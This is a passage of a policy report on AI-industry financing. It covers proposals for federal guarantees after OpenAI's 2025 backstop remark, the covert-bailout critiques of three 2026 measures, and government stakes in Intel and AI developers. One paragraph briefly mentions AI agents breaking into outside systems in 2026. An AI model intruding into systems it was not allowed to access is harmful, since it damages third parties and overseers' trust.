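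His practical objections are stronger, but several depend on a boom. Engineers are expensive because companies compete for them, and chips are expensive because companies want more than manufacturers can make. After a crash, both would cost less, which would make public AI cheaper, although the government would be building it with equipment and staff that private investors had paid to assemble.

One of Lockwood's objections would still apply after a crash. He asks what would happen to a public data centre when Congress fails to pass a budget and parts of the government shut down. If $10 billion of chips lasted five years, each idle day would waste more than $5 million.

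## OpenAI's request for a federal backstop and the bailout dispute

Nineteen days before Trump launched the Genesis Mission, OpenAI's finance chief suggested that the US government might guarantee some of the company's borrowing. Her remark started a dispute about whether taxpayers would rescue AI companies. By the end of 2026, it had spread to bond rules, penalties for cyberattacks and a law on building permits, which some critics called disguised bailouts.

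### What OpenAI asked for

OpenAI had already asked for public money more quietly. On 27 October 2025 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. Companies that build chip factories in the United States can claim 35% of the cost as a tax credit, and Lehane wanted the administration to extend the credit to AI data centres, AI server makers and electricity grid parts such as transformers. He also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for American manufacturers, partly to make the country less dependent on Chinese supplies.

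A 35% credit on a $10 billion data centre is worth up to $3.5 billion. Companies can collect the chip credit in cash even if they owe no tax, so a developer with losses could have used a version extended to data centres. The developer would still have had to finance the building first.

On 5 November OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, told a Wall Street Journal conference that she hoped banks, private equity and perhaps the government would help the company pay for its chips. She described the government's role as "the backstop, the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". That night she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a government backstop for its infrastructure commitments, and that the word had muddied her point. She said she had meant that the government and private companies both needed to play their part in building industrial capacity.

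The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that there would be "no federal bailout for AI". He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, others would take its place. He added that he didn't think anyone had really asked for a bailout, and that the administration did want to make permits and power generation easier.

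Sam Altman then posted a statement saying that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. He said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees only for American chip factories. He thought governments might reasonably build and own AI infrastructure themselves, as long as they also kept the profits. He also gave the figures that had made people nervous: OpenAI had commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and expected its revenue to reach an annual rate of about $20 billion by the end of 2025.

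Within days, reporters picked up Lehane's letter and asked whether it contradicted Altman. Altman replied that helping American manufacturers was very different from guaranteeing loans to OpenAI. That distinction is fair for the loan guarantees, but it doesn't cover the tax credit, which Lehane wanted for data centres too. OpenAI had therefore asked for public money towards buildings like its own.

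OpenAI could raise plenty of money in late 2025 and wanted to raise more on better terms, so none of this was a request for a rescue. The tax credit would have supplemented private investment, and the guarantee would have insured it.

### How a guarantee moves risk to taxpayers

Suppose a company borrows $10 billion to build a data centre when the US government can borrow at 4%. The lender thinks there is a 5% chance each year that the company will fail. If it does, the lender could sell the building for $4 billion and would lose the other $6 billion. On average the lender would lose $300 million a year, or 3% of the loan, so it charges about 7%.

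If the government guarantees the whole loan, the lender has nothing to fear from a failure and accepts about 4%.

| | Without a guarantee | With a guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Interest the company pays each year | $700 million | $400 million |
| Lender's loss if the company fails | $6 billion | None |
| Taxpayers' loss if the company fails | None | $6 billion |
| Taxpayers' average cost each year | None | $300 million |

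The company saves $300 million a year, and taxpayers take on an expected loss of the same size. The data centre is no safer than before. The government could charge the company $300 million a year to cover the risk, but the company would then gain nothing from the lower rate.

Friar said a guarantee would also let a company borrow more against each building. A cautious lender might advance only $7 billion of the $10 billion without a guarantee, but $9 billion with one. With the guarantee, the company would need $1 billion of its own money instead of $3 billion, and would have less to lose if the project went wrong.

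Taxpayers could lose more if the government guarantees many similar loans. If it guaranteed 20 such loans and the failures were unrelated, about one company would fail each year and taxpayers would pay $6 billion. But AI data centres depend on the same few tenants, so they would tend to fail together. If ten failed in one year, and a glut of empty buildings cut the price to $2 billion each, taxpayers would owe $80 billion.

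OpenAI's commitments were larger still, at $1.4 trillion. If lenders had financed half of that on the terms in the table, the expected cost to taxpayers would have been about $21 billion a year. That is slightly more than the federal government spent on AI contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

When lenders panic, a guarantee can save a company more than it costs taxpayers. If frightened lenders want 12% although the chance of failure is still 5%, the guarantee saves the company $800 million a year and costs taxpayers $300 million on average. This is the best economic argument for a backstop, but it requires officials to judge the risk better than lenders do during a crash.

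A full federal guarantee would probably still attract lenders in a crash, because investors who pull out of risky companies usually want government-backed debt. A lender that refused OpenAI at 12% might lend at 4% if the US Treasury guaranteed the loan. If the government covered only 80% of each loan, lenders would have to rely on the borrower to repay the rest, and many might stay away.

### Would other companies replace a failed one?

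Sacks's reasoning works well when one developer's business fails. If bad management had ruined OpenAI in November 2025, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI would still have had strong models. OpenAI's customers and researchers could have moved to those companies, and the United States would have lost little ground to China.

If OpenAI failed, rivals could replace its models more easily than its payments to suppliers. Oracle expects $300 billion from OpenAI over five years, and a competitor that hired OpenAI's researchers would have no reason to take on that contract. Oracle's lenders would suffer losses and might then refuse to finance data centres for other developers, which could spread the problem to the whole industry.

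Sacks didn't say what would happen if investors left all the developers at once. His argument partly covers a crash that spares the hyperscalers, because Google and Meta could keep training models with their own cash and buy their failed rivals' chips. The race would continue without public money, but with fewer American competitors. Sacks's promise doesn't address the case where Google and Meta also cut back. No company would then be left to take the others' place, and the government would have to replace private money to keep the race going.

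He seemed more worried about this kind of crash on 24 November, when he wrote on X that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth and that a reversal would risk a recession. He wasn't proposing a rescue, but an official who thinks that way would find it hard not to intervene in a crash, even if China had no AI industry.

Trump had also allowed for loan guarantees before Friar spoke. In July 2025 he ordered the Department of Commerce to start an initiative to offer financial support to qualifying data-centre projects, as AI Now Institute's *Reassert Congressional Authority over White House AI Executive Order Overreach* points out. The executive order lists loans and loan guarantees among the possible forms of support. AI Now, a research group critical of the big technology companies, wants Congress to use its control over federal spending to supervise any such support.

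So the administration was willing in principle to support data centres that companies wanted to build, but ruled out rescuing companies that had failed. A developer in trouble would try to describe its request as support for construction.

### Overt and covert bailouts

In the post where he ruled out a bailout, Sacks also promised easier permits and more electricity. Some critics argue that such help can be a bailout too. They rely on a distinction that Cheryl Block, a law professor, drew in 1992 after hundreds of American savings and loans, which were mortgage lenders, had collapsed.

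Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) summarise Block's two categories of bailout in *How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*. In an overt bailout, the government openly gives a failing business cash or guarantees its debts. In a covert bailout, it props up a distressed business through measures that hide the purpose and the beneficiary, such as relaxing regulations, cutting taxes or keeping out competitors.

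The savings and loans received both kinds of bailout. Many were insolvent by the early 1980s, and regulators relaxed accounting standards so that the lenders could stay open. This cost the government nothing at first, but some of the lenders then gambled with their depositors' money and lost much more. The government had to repay the depositors, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion. A covert bailout can therefore be expensive, and taxpayers may have to pay for it long after the officials who approved it have left.

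Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer apply the idea to three measures from 2026: an exemption for data-centre bonds, a White House proposal on cyber liability, and a law that speeds up permits for energy projects. They see all three as part of one campaign to protect the AI industry from the consequences of its own bubble.

The word "bailout" fits only if the business is in distress. Parts of the AI industry were under strain in late 2026. Investors sold off CoreWeave's bonds in October, and Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer describe investors beginning to flee AI stocks in November. But that month investors also bought about $81 billion of Anthropic's shares and lent Oracle $10 billion. An industry that can still raise that much is not yet failing, though some of its weaker companies may be.

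### The exemption for data-centre bonds

In a data-centre securitisation, the owner of several data centres puts them into a separate company, which sells bonds and pays the bondholders from the data centres' income. Similar bonds based on bad mortgages helped cause the 2008 financial crisis. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act, which generally requires a company that packages loans into bonds to keep 5% of the risk. A company that sells $1 billion of such bonds keeps roughly $50 million of exposure, which gives it a reason not to include loans it expects to fail.

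On 23 July 2026 the law firm Latham & Watkins asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) whether data-centre bonds fall under these rules. The SEC's staff answered six days later that they don't, according to *Data centre securitisation* (Stan, 2026). The answer drew wide attention in August, after Nvidia and several large investment firms announced $500 billion of financing for AI infrastructure.

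Latham's argument rested on the definition in the rules, which apply to assets that turn into cash within a fixed period and then cease to exist. A mortgage fits because it ends when the borrower repays it, but a data centre is still standing after its owner has repaid the bonds, and it may even have gained value. The bondholders' income also depends on how well the data centre is run, because the operator has to pay for electricity, repairs and security first.

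Besides the 5% requirement, the exemption lifts the detailed disclosure rules for asset-backed bonds and a one-year ban on certain conflicts of interest with investors, according to Alston & Bird's *SEC Releases Guidance on Data Center Securitizations* (2026). Most sellers had been complying because they weren't sure whether the law required it.

Supporters, most of them lawyers who arrange these deals, say the decision settles a legal doubt that has existed since the market began and makes data centres cheaper to finance. In *Latham Letter Delivers Regulatory Clarity for Data Center Securitizations*, Latham & Watkins tells clients that voluntary compliance is no longer necessary.

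The legal argument is reasonable, and a court might well accept it, but it is less relevant to why Congress wanted sellers to keep some of the risk. A seller who keeps none of a data centre's debt has less reason to check whether the tenant will still be paying rent in ten years, however durable the building is.

The staff's letter is not a rule and has no legal force. Sellers of other kinds of bonds, such as Alston & Bird's example of bonds backed by AI chips, have to assess their own position. Bonds based on a single mortgage over a data centre remain fully regulated.

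The exemption moves risk from sellers to the investors who buy the bonds, not to taxpayers, so "bailout" is the wrong word for it. The staff also issued it during a record year for AI borrowing, and it depends on willing investors, since lighter rules won't persuade anyone to buy data-centre bonds in a crash. But Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer are right to worry about where the debt ends up. If pension funds and insurers buy a lot of it and data centres then fail, Congress would face pressure to protect savers, and the exemption would have made an overt bailout more likely.

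### The proposal on cyber liability

On 12 November 2026, Trump's AI task force met at the White House and advised federal agencies to be more lenient with companies that report cyber incidents. Trump had set up the group, called the Super Intelligence Force, in September after AI agents broke into outside systems. Eastland (2026) reports in Bloomberg's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* that officials want agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months and possibly longer.

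The officials reason that a company may hide a serious breach if reporting it leads to a fine, and other companies then don't learn how the attack worked. Aviation regulators have long offered pilots a similar bargain to get them to report mistakes. The proposal was still a sharp change for the task force, which a month earlier had warned developers that they must report and fix security incidents or face consequences.

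Accounts differ on who would benefit. Eastland describes an incentive for AI companies to report critical incidents. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026) describes relief for companies affected by AI-driven attacks if they report voluntarily and in good faith. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), drawing on Reuters, mentions banks, energy companies and emergency services. A bank attacked by an AI agent has a much better claim to leniency than the agent's developer.

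Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer take the less generous view, calling the proposal a new rule that protects developers from damages after high-profile hacks. But the proposal is advice that agencies can ignore, and it concerns penalties from regulators. A hacked company could presumably still sue the developer for compensation.

If the relief does cover developers, it is a favour to them and may weaken their incentive to prevent the next break-in. It would do almost nothing to fund AI, because a developer that can't pay its cloud bill would still be insolvent if an agency decided not to fine it.

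### The permitting law

The largest of the three measures is the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, or BAAJA. Two Democratic senators, Sheldon Whitehouse and Martin Heinrich, wrote it with two Republicans, Shelley Moore Capito and Mike Lee. Crosby and Sims (2026), in *Fossil fuels get guarantees. Renewables get promises*, report that the Senate voted 73–25 on 9 November to advance it. The Senate passed it 62–33 ten days later, according to Maloney (2026), in *The AI Land Grab Behind America’s “Affordability” Bill*. The House approved it 249–176 on 1 December, and Trump signed it two days later, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 2347 Signed into Law* (2026).

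BAAJA sets faster timetables for permits, narrows environmental reviews, limits lawsuits against projects and makes it harder for a president to cancel a permit. It covers solar farms and power lines as well as gas pipelines. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act Into Law* (2026), the act also gives the federal government more authority over interstate power lines.

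The text is mostly about energy, but *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth* (Blum, 2026) considers it "very much a data center bill", because a shortage of power is the main obstacle to new AI data centres. One small programme offers local governments technical advice about data centres. Congress also meant the law to make data-centre developers pay for their own power.

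Supporters of the permitting reform had different reasons for backing it. The White House's *President Trump Signs Landmark Permitting Reform to Cut Energy Bills* (2026) presents it as a way to lower household bills. Renewable-energy companies need new power lines to carry electricity from windy and sunny regions to cities, and permits for those lines have been especially hard to get. Labour unions wanted the construction work. A coalition that lobbied for permitting reform did invoke the AI race, arguing in a letter quoted in Johnson's *Permitting the AI Bubble* (2026) that faster permits would let American companies build the data centres needed to lead in AI.

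Most environmental groups opposed the law, partly because Trump's officials will apply it for the next two years. Abigail Dillen of Earthjustice Action told Blum that the law strips away core environmental protections and speeds up "dirty data centers". Critics interviewed for *Congress’s Permitting Bill Is a ‘Massive Giveaway’* (Chow, 2026) expected it to help companies build gas-powered data centres.

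Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer go further, saying BAAJA has all the marks of a covert bailout. They argue that it would help put AI beyond market discipline, and that the industry rushed to secure it before a less friendly Congress arrived. The timing supports part of their argument. But BAAJA gives companies nothing to pay their creditors with, so a company with a permit and no customers would still go bankrupt.

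It is fair to call BAAJA a giveaway if it does as much environmental damage as critics fear, since developers would gain and other people would live with the pollution. But it is not a bailout, because it helps companies that have the money to build and are waiting for permission. In a crash, faster permits would lose most of their value, as a DX rating would. BAAJA could make a crash somewhat worse if it lets companies borrow to build more data centres than they can fill.

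Federal lending is a better example for Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer's argument. AI Now's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* lists a $1 billion federal loan to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which will supply power for Microsoft's data centres. Here public money does pay for something AI needs. The loan wasn't a rescue, since it went to a power project with one of the world's richest companies as its customer, but an official could use the same method to help a weaker borrower.

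### Opposition from the left and the right

Some campaigners want politicians to rule out a bailout before anyone asks for one. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, by Scherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, sets out a plan for responding to a crash. The report describes the AI boom as a dangerous speculative bubble and urges policymakers to prepare now to resist the companies' demands.

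In November 2026, the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on the federal government, called on Democrats to rule out public funds for the AI industry "under any circumstance" (*RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout*, 2026).

The group had explained its political reasoning in August. In *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment*, Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argue that Barack Obama wasted a historic opportunity after 2008, because voters came to believe he had rescued bankers and left everyone else to cope alone. They think that if AI crashes, Democrats can build a lasting majority by refusing to save Altman, Musk and the rest of the industry.

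Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis also describe AI as a heavily indebted sector that could devastate the economy if it ran short of cash. If they are right, refusing a bailout would hurt many people who never owned AI shares, and the promise to refuse one would be hardest to keep when it mattered. They could answer that the government should help workers and households directly and let the companies fail. That policy would be coherent, but it would leave AI's financing gap unfilled.

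These campaigners are a small, overlapping group, so their agreement is weak evidence of how Democrats in Congress would vote. Gyauch-Lewis, who works for the Revolving Door Project, co-wrote the August essay and also wrote the article on BAAJA with Scherer.

Some conservatives oppose a rescue for a different reason. *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026), published in the right-wing magazine The New American, says that government shareholdings in AI companies would concentrate even more power in Washington. Sacks's promise also rested on the free-market idea that competition makes any single company replaceable.

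It would be hard to design a rescue that satisfied both sides. Many people on the left might accept one more readily if the public received shares, because taxpayers would then gain from a recovery, but Kyrylenko objects to the shares. A plain guarantee would keep the government out of the boardroom but leave the gains with existing owners, the outcome Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis most object to.

### The security case for a rescue

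Altman had predicted federal involvement before he said that OpenAI didn't want it. In a podcast with the economist Tyler Cowen, released on the day of Friar's remark, he said that once something is big enough, the federal government becomes the insurer of last resort, citing past financial crises as examples. In his statement the next day, he said he had meant disasters such as a huge cyberattack carried out with AI, not unpaid bills for data centres.

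The case for a rescue on security grounds follows from beliefs that some officials and advisers already hold. The Action Plan treats dominance as an imperative, and Kuiken wants to insure against a Chinese surprise. People who share those beliefs would find it strange to let American AI development stall because bond investors had become too nervous to lend, since they consider coming second much worse than paying for a rescue.

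This argument doesn't justify saving the shareholders. If the government bought a bankrupt developer's data centre cheaply from its creditors, officials worried about China would get much of what they want. Opponents of bailouts might object to the spending, but they could hardly say it had rescued the owners.

A sale of this kind preserves what already exists but does little to pay for next year's data centres. Creditors who have just lost most of their money would be slow to finance more. If security requires the United States to keep building at the pace of 2026, the government would have to pay for construction itself or protect new lenders from losses. Opponents of a rescue can expect the strongest pressure to be for guarantees on new loans, because these help the industry without looking like a gift to people who made bad investments.

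### Voters and the new Congress

Americans were already wary of AI in 2025, before any crash. In a Pew Research Center survey that year, half of adults said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. Gallup found that 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI's development.

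Neither survey asked about a rescue, and both came before the break-ins and public alarm of 2026. People who dislike AI might still support emergency spending if they feared for their jobs or pensions. But the Gallup result suggests that presenting a rescue as part of an AI race could be a hard way to win public support, since most respondents said they would accept slower development.

Public anger at data centres and AI grew during the November 2026 midterm elections, according to Blum. Democrats take their new majority in Congress in January 2027, and even BAAJA's supporters saw less chance of passing a similar law after that. Trump will control the federal agencies for another two years, so his officials could keep issuing exemptions like the SEC's and advice like the task force's. But a direct appropriation for AI companies would need the consent of Democrats who have just campaigned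 against him.

The Democrats most likely to vote for a rescue are the 46 House members who supported BAAJA. That law was meant to lower electricity prices and add clean power, and it gave no cash to AI companies. These members would find it much harder to vote to pay those companies' debts, and most of their Democratic colleagues voted against even BAAJA.

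## Government shareholdings: from Intel to OpenAI

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take about a tenth of Intel, a struggling American chipmaker. This is the clearest case so far of a government using public money to support a troubled technology company on security grounds. Since then President Trump has talked about taking shares in OpenAI and its rivals. Government shareholdings could replace private money only if the government pays for the shares. But even if it pays nothing, owning shares may change how the government responds to a crash.

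### How Intel's grants became shares

Intel lost $19 billion in 2024, and its revenue had fallen 16% in two years, according to Semafor's *Intel shares jump after reports US govt may buy stake* (2025). It was also the only company that both developed and made the most advanced processors in the United States. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that the country could not rely on Taiwan for its chips, as Gill reports in *Lutnick Says US May Take Intel Stake To Counter China Risk*.

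The US government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433.3 million new shares, or 9.9% of Intel. All of the money came from government awards that Intel had already won but not yet received. According to Intel's announcement, $5.7 billion came from grants under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, a programme to make chips for the military.

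Intel was waiting partly because Trump's officials had put the grants on hold. TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026) summarizes WIRED's findings from documents in a shareholder's lawsuit. A Commerce Department lawyer offered to release the money in return for roughly a tenth of the company. He said the board could refuse, but that refusing "will have consequences" he couldn't predict. He also suggested that a friend in the administration might help Intel with customers. The directors found the terms unattractive but approved them within days.

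The shareholder, Richard Paisner, calls the deal an "extortionary" seizure, according to Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026). Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won faster payment. The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act allows the deal.

Even the share price seems to have been based on the grants. A court filing described in Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US* suggests that the price was set by dividing the unpaid awards by the number of shares that would make up 9.9% of Intel. This gave $20.47 a share, when the market price was $24.80. Fortune (2025) reported that the government therefore had a paper profit of $1.9 billion on the first day.

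The government accepted shares in Intel in place of promises about factories, which left Intel freer to decide how to use the money. Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, explains that the government would pay the $5.7 billion early and release the company from most of its obligations under the grant agreement. The government also gave up its right to reclaim or share profits from $2.2 billion it had already paid.

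The $8.9 billion was small for a chipmaker. Intel had spent $108 billion on buildings and equipment over the previous five years, so the money would cover about five months at that rate. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2025) doubted that the government would be "the savior" if it only reused grants. Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said after the deal that he didn't need the grant, according to Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025). Tan had good reason to sound confident in public, but both remarks suggest that the government had not just saved Intel from collapse.

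### What the government can do as Intel's owner

The government has no seat on Intel's board. It must vote its shares as the board recommends, unless a proposal would break the agreement or damage Intel's relationship with the government. It couldn't sell the shares for the first year and can now sell them only through large public offerings.

The security purpose is clearest in the warrants. They let the government buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each within five years, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. At the late-November share price of $57.40, using the warrants would transfer about $9 billion from Intel's other shareholders to the government. Intel's directors would have to weigh that cost before selling the foundry business.

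A neutral party holds 158.7 million of the shares in escrow until the government pays Intel the Secure Enclave money. Under another clause, if the government never pays some of that money, it still receives half of the shares left in escrow for free, and Intel cancels the rest.

### Who paid for Intel's recovery

The government's Intel shares were worth about $61 billion at their peak on 22 June 2026. By 6 November, after Intel's shares fell 29% in a day, they were worth about $24 billion (Phillips, 2026, *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*). That was still 2.75 times what the government paid.

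When Intel needed more money, it turned to private investors. In August 2026 it sold $20 billion of new shares at $95 each (Intel, 2026). Tan called Lutnick beforehand, and Lutnick approved the sale but declined to buy any shares, according to Semafor's *Lip-Bu Tan sought US blessing for Intel's stock sale* (2026). The money will help pay for AI projects such as Intel's delayed factory in Ohio. By late November, buyers who had kept their shares had lost about 40%.

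The government's involvement may have made those investors more willing to buy. Nvidia put $5 billion into Intel four months after the government's deal. eWeek's *White House Encouraged Apple to Use Intel Foundry* (2026) describes a Wall Street Journal report that the administration had also pressed Apple, during talks about tariffs on imported semiconductors, to have Intel make some of its chips. A promise of customers could be worth more to a chipmaker than the government's $8.9 billion. But AI companies were buying chips as fast as they could be made, and Intel's data-centre revenue rose 78% in one quarter of 2026, so the stake deserves only part of the credit.

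After an AI crash, Nvidia would be poorer and few investors would want $20 billion of new shares in an AI company. A similar deal would have to work without the private money that followed Intel's. The government would also need another source of cash, because OpenAI and Anthropic have no multi-billion-dollar grants that it could convert into shares.

### Shares in quantum computing companies

In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed letters of intent to give nine companies $2.013 billion for quantum computing, which uses the physics of very small particles to do some calculations that ordinary computers can't. Most of the money would go to chip factories. IBM would receive $1 billion and GlobalFoundries $375 million, according to Manufacturing Dive, which leaves $638 million for seven smaller companies, including D-Wave and Rigetti.

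In return, the government would get shares. It would receive about 1% of GlobalFoundries, and the department didn't disclose the sizes of the other stakes, according to SiliconANGLE's *US issues $2B+ in grants to IBM, others for quantum computing initiatives* (2026). The stakes would be passive minority holdings, and the letters aren't binding, according to Quantum Computing Report.

These deals are better evidence than the Intel deal that the government will put new money into a technology on security grounds, since the companies weren't already owed the money. But the money comes from the CHIPS Act, so Congress had approved it years earlier for semiconductors. The department also presents the shares as protection for taxpayers, according to Optics & Photonics News. On that view, the government's main aim is to fund the technology, and the shares let it recover some of the cost if the technology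 works.

The sums are small compared with spending on frontier AI. The $2 billion for all nine companies would pay for about ten days of the computing that Anthropic has committed to buy over the next year.

### From Sanders's tax to OpenAI's offer

On 1 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, told the Senate that the public should own half of the largest AI companies. He proposed a one-time 50% tax that the companies would pay in shares, and introduced a bill on 18 June. The bill covers companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*). Companies with other businesses, such as Google, would have to split off the AI part.

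The shares would go into a public fund worth about $7 trillion, according to Senator Bernie Sanders' office (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 5% a year would give every American more than $1,000. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt the public.

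A tax paid in shares is unusual but has some precedent. LPE Project, a site on law and political economy, points out that in 1929 the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells, which the state returned to Chesapeake Bay for future oysters to grow on.

Trump took up a friendlier version of the idea on 5 June. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner of the AI companies (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He added that he and Sanders weren't far apart on the economics. Later that month he said a stake would make Americans rich and help them like AI better (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*).

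Sam Altman and White House officials had discussed for more than a year how OpenAI might donate shares to the government. In April 2026 the company published a proposal for a "Public Wealth Fund" that could pay households. On 2 July the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested a 5% stake, worth $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government*). The talks were at an early stage, and the plan might need an act of Congress.

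According to the same report, cited in Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), Altman wanted the other leading developers to give 5% as well. Anthropic hasn't followed. In June, Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) described it as "sitting it out", and in July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that the company and the administration had not discussed a government stake. OpenAI seems to be the only frontier developer that has offered shares.

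By the autumn Trump still hadn't decided whether to take shares in the leading labs. In an interview that TIME published on 1 October he ruled out nationalising them, but when asked why the government didn't take shares in them as it had in Intel, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that." *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also said the Intel stake had made the country about $60 billion, though the profit was about $52 billion even at the June peak. No frontier developer appears to have agreed to give or sell the government shares by early December.

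### Buying shares and being given them

Suppose an AI company is worth $1 trillion and the government wants 5% of it. There are three ways to get there.

| | Government buys new shares from the company | Government buys existing shares from an investor | Company gives the government new shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government pays | $52.6 billion | $50 billion | Nothing |
| Company receives | $52.6 billion | Nothing | Nothing |
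| Government's shares are worth | $52.6 billion | $50 billion | $50 billion |
| Other owners' shares are worth | $1 trillion | $950 billion, and the seller has $50 billion in cash | $950 billion |

The first price is slightly higher because the government's cash makes the company more valuable, and 5% of $1,052.6 billion is $52.6 billion. The company could spend that money on chips. The sum would cover about nine months of computing at the rate Anthropic has promised to pay over the next year, so a purchase like this could fill part of a financing gap.

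OpenAI's offer belongs in the last column. The company would have no more money than before, and its existing owners would be $50 billion poorer. Sanders's tax works the same way on a much larger scale, since the other owners would lose half their holdings. It might slightly widen a financing gap if investors feared that Congress would repeat the "one-time" tax and so paid less for new shares. Intel's deal is also closer to the last column, despite looking like the first on paper, because the company gave up shares for money it had already been awarded.

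Now that Anthropic's shares trade on the stock market, the government could also buy some without asking the company. Anthropic would receive none of the money, although the purchases might raise the share price and make it easier for Anthropic to sell new shares later.

### A reason to rescue

Companies rarely give away $42.6 billion, and OpenAI may be offering the shares to gain a hidden backstop, because a government that owns part of the company would be reluctant to let it fail. OpenAI's finance chief openly suggested a federal guarantee in November 2025, but the talks about shares had begun months earlier, so the offer wasn't simply a second attempt after that idea failed. It could still serve the same aim. A federal guarantee on half of OpenAI's commitments would be worth about $21 billion a year, which would roughly match the value of the shares in two years. The reported offer doesn't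 ask for a guarantee.

How strongly a stake would push the government towards a rescue depends on the size of the stake and the kind of rescue. Suppose the same company needs $60 billion to pay its bills after a crash. With that money, it has an 80% chance of surviving, and its shares will recover to $500 billion if it does. Without the money, it goes bankrupt and its shares are worthless.

If a government owned 5% of the company's shares, it could expect a rescue to save it $20 billion on average, so giving the company $60 billion would be a bad investment. Guaranteeing a $60 billion loan would look like a good one, because the government would pay only if the company failed anyway, and the guarantee would cost it $12 billion on average. If it owned 50%, it could expect a rescue to save it $200 billion, so even giving the company $60 billion would look profitable.

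Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government". That is true only in the sense that taxpayers wouldn't have paid for the shares. If the companies' value halved, the fund would lose $3.5 trillion and each American's yearly payment would fall by about $500. Millions of households, including many that had never bought a share, would then have a direct reason to want the government to rescue the companies.

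A 5% stake would create much less of this pressure, but it would also share much less of the gains. At their valuations in July, 5% of both OpenAI and Anthropic would have been worth about $91 billion. Paying out 5% of that each year would give each American about $13. Loss-making companies can't easily pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell shares to pay even that.

Owning shares would also give the government a reason to rescue a developer's shareholders, even though that would cost more than letting the developer go bankrupt and buying its data centres from the creditors. In a bankruptcy, the government would lose its whole stake, because shareholders receive nothing until creditors have been repaid.

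But governments rescue companies they don't own. In the crisis that began in 2008, the US government put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker General Motors in return for about 60% of it, and eventually lost roughly $10 billion (Liedtke, 2025, *Trump in talks for government to take 10% stake in Intel*). The threat to jobs and suppliers was reason enough to step in before the government held any shares. If a frontier developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in contracts neared bankruptcy, the damage to other companies would probably matter more to the decision to rescue it than a 5% government stake.

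Intel hasn't yet provided a real test. The government doesn't seem to have done anything to support the shares when they lost 60% of their value in 2026, but Intel's business was growing and it wasn't about to run out of money.

The suspicion that OpenAI's offer hides a backstop is therefore partly right. A five per cent stake is too small to justify paying a company's debts, but it does make a guarantee more tempting. A fund could reduce that temptation by gradually selling its shares and investing in other industries, so that households kept the gains without depending on AI companies.

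### Owning a company and regulating it

A government that holds shares in AI developers would also profit from some of the decisions it makes as their regulator. If a safety rule cut the value of a $1 trillion company by 10%, a government with a 5% stake would lose $5 billion on paper. Dropping the rule would reverse the loss without a vote in Congress. Abdullahi (2026) raises this conflict between the roles of shareholder and regulator in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. Trump already opposes AI regulation, so a stake might not change his decisions much, but it would give later presidents the same incentive to drop such rules.

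The Commerce Department is both a shareholder and a regulator. It holds the Intel shares, and it issued the June 2026 order restricting Anthropic's best models, then lifted the order on 1 July. If it had owned 5% of Anthropic, the order would have reduced the value of its own investment. If it had instead owned 5% of OpenAI and none of Anthropic, the order would have helped a company it partly owned against a competitor.

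Altman's suggestion that every leading developer give 5% would remove most of that favouritism, but newer companies would still be at a disadvantage because their regulator would have a stake in their rivals. Intel, which earns 76% of its revenue outside the United States, warned investors that other countries might impose extra rules on it because the American government partly owns it. A frontier developer with many foreign customers would face the same risk, and it would need more money if it lost those customers.

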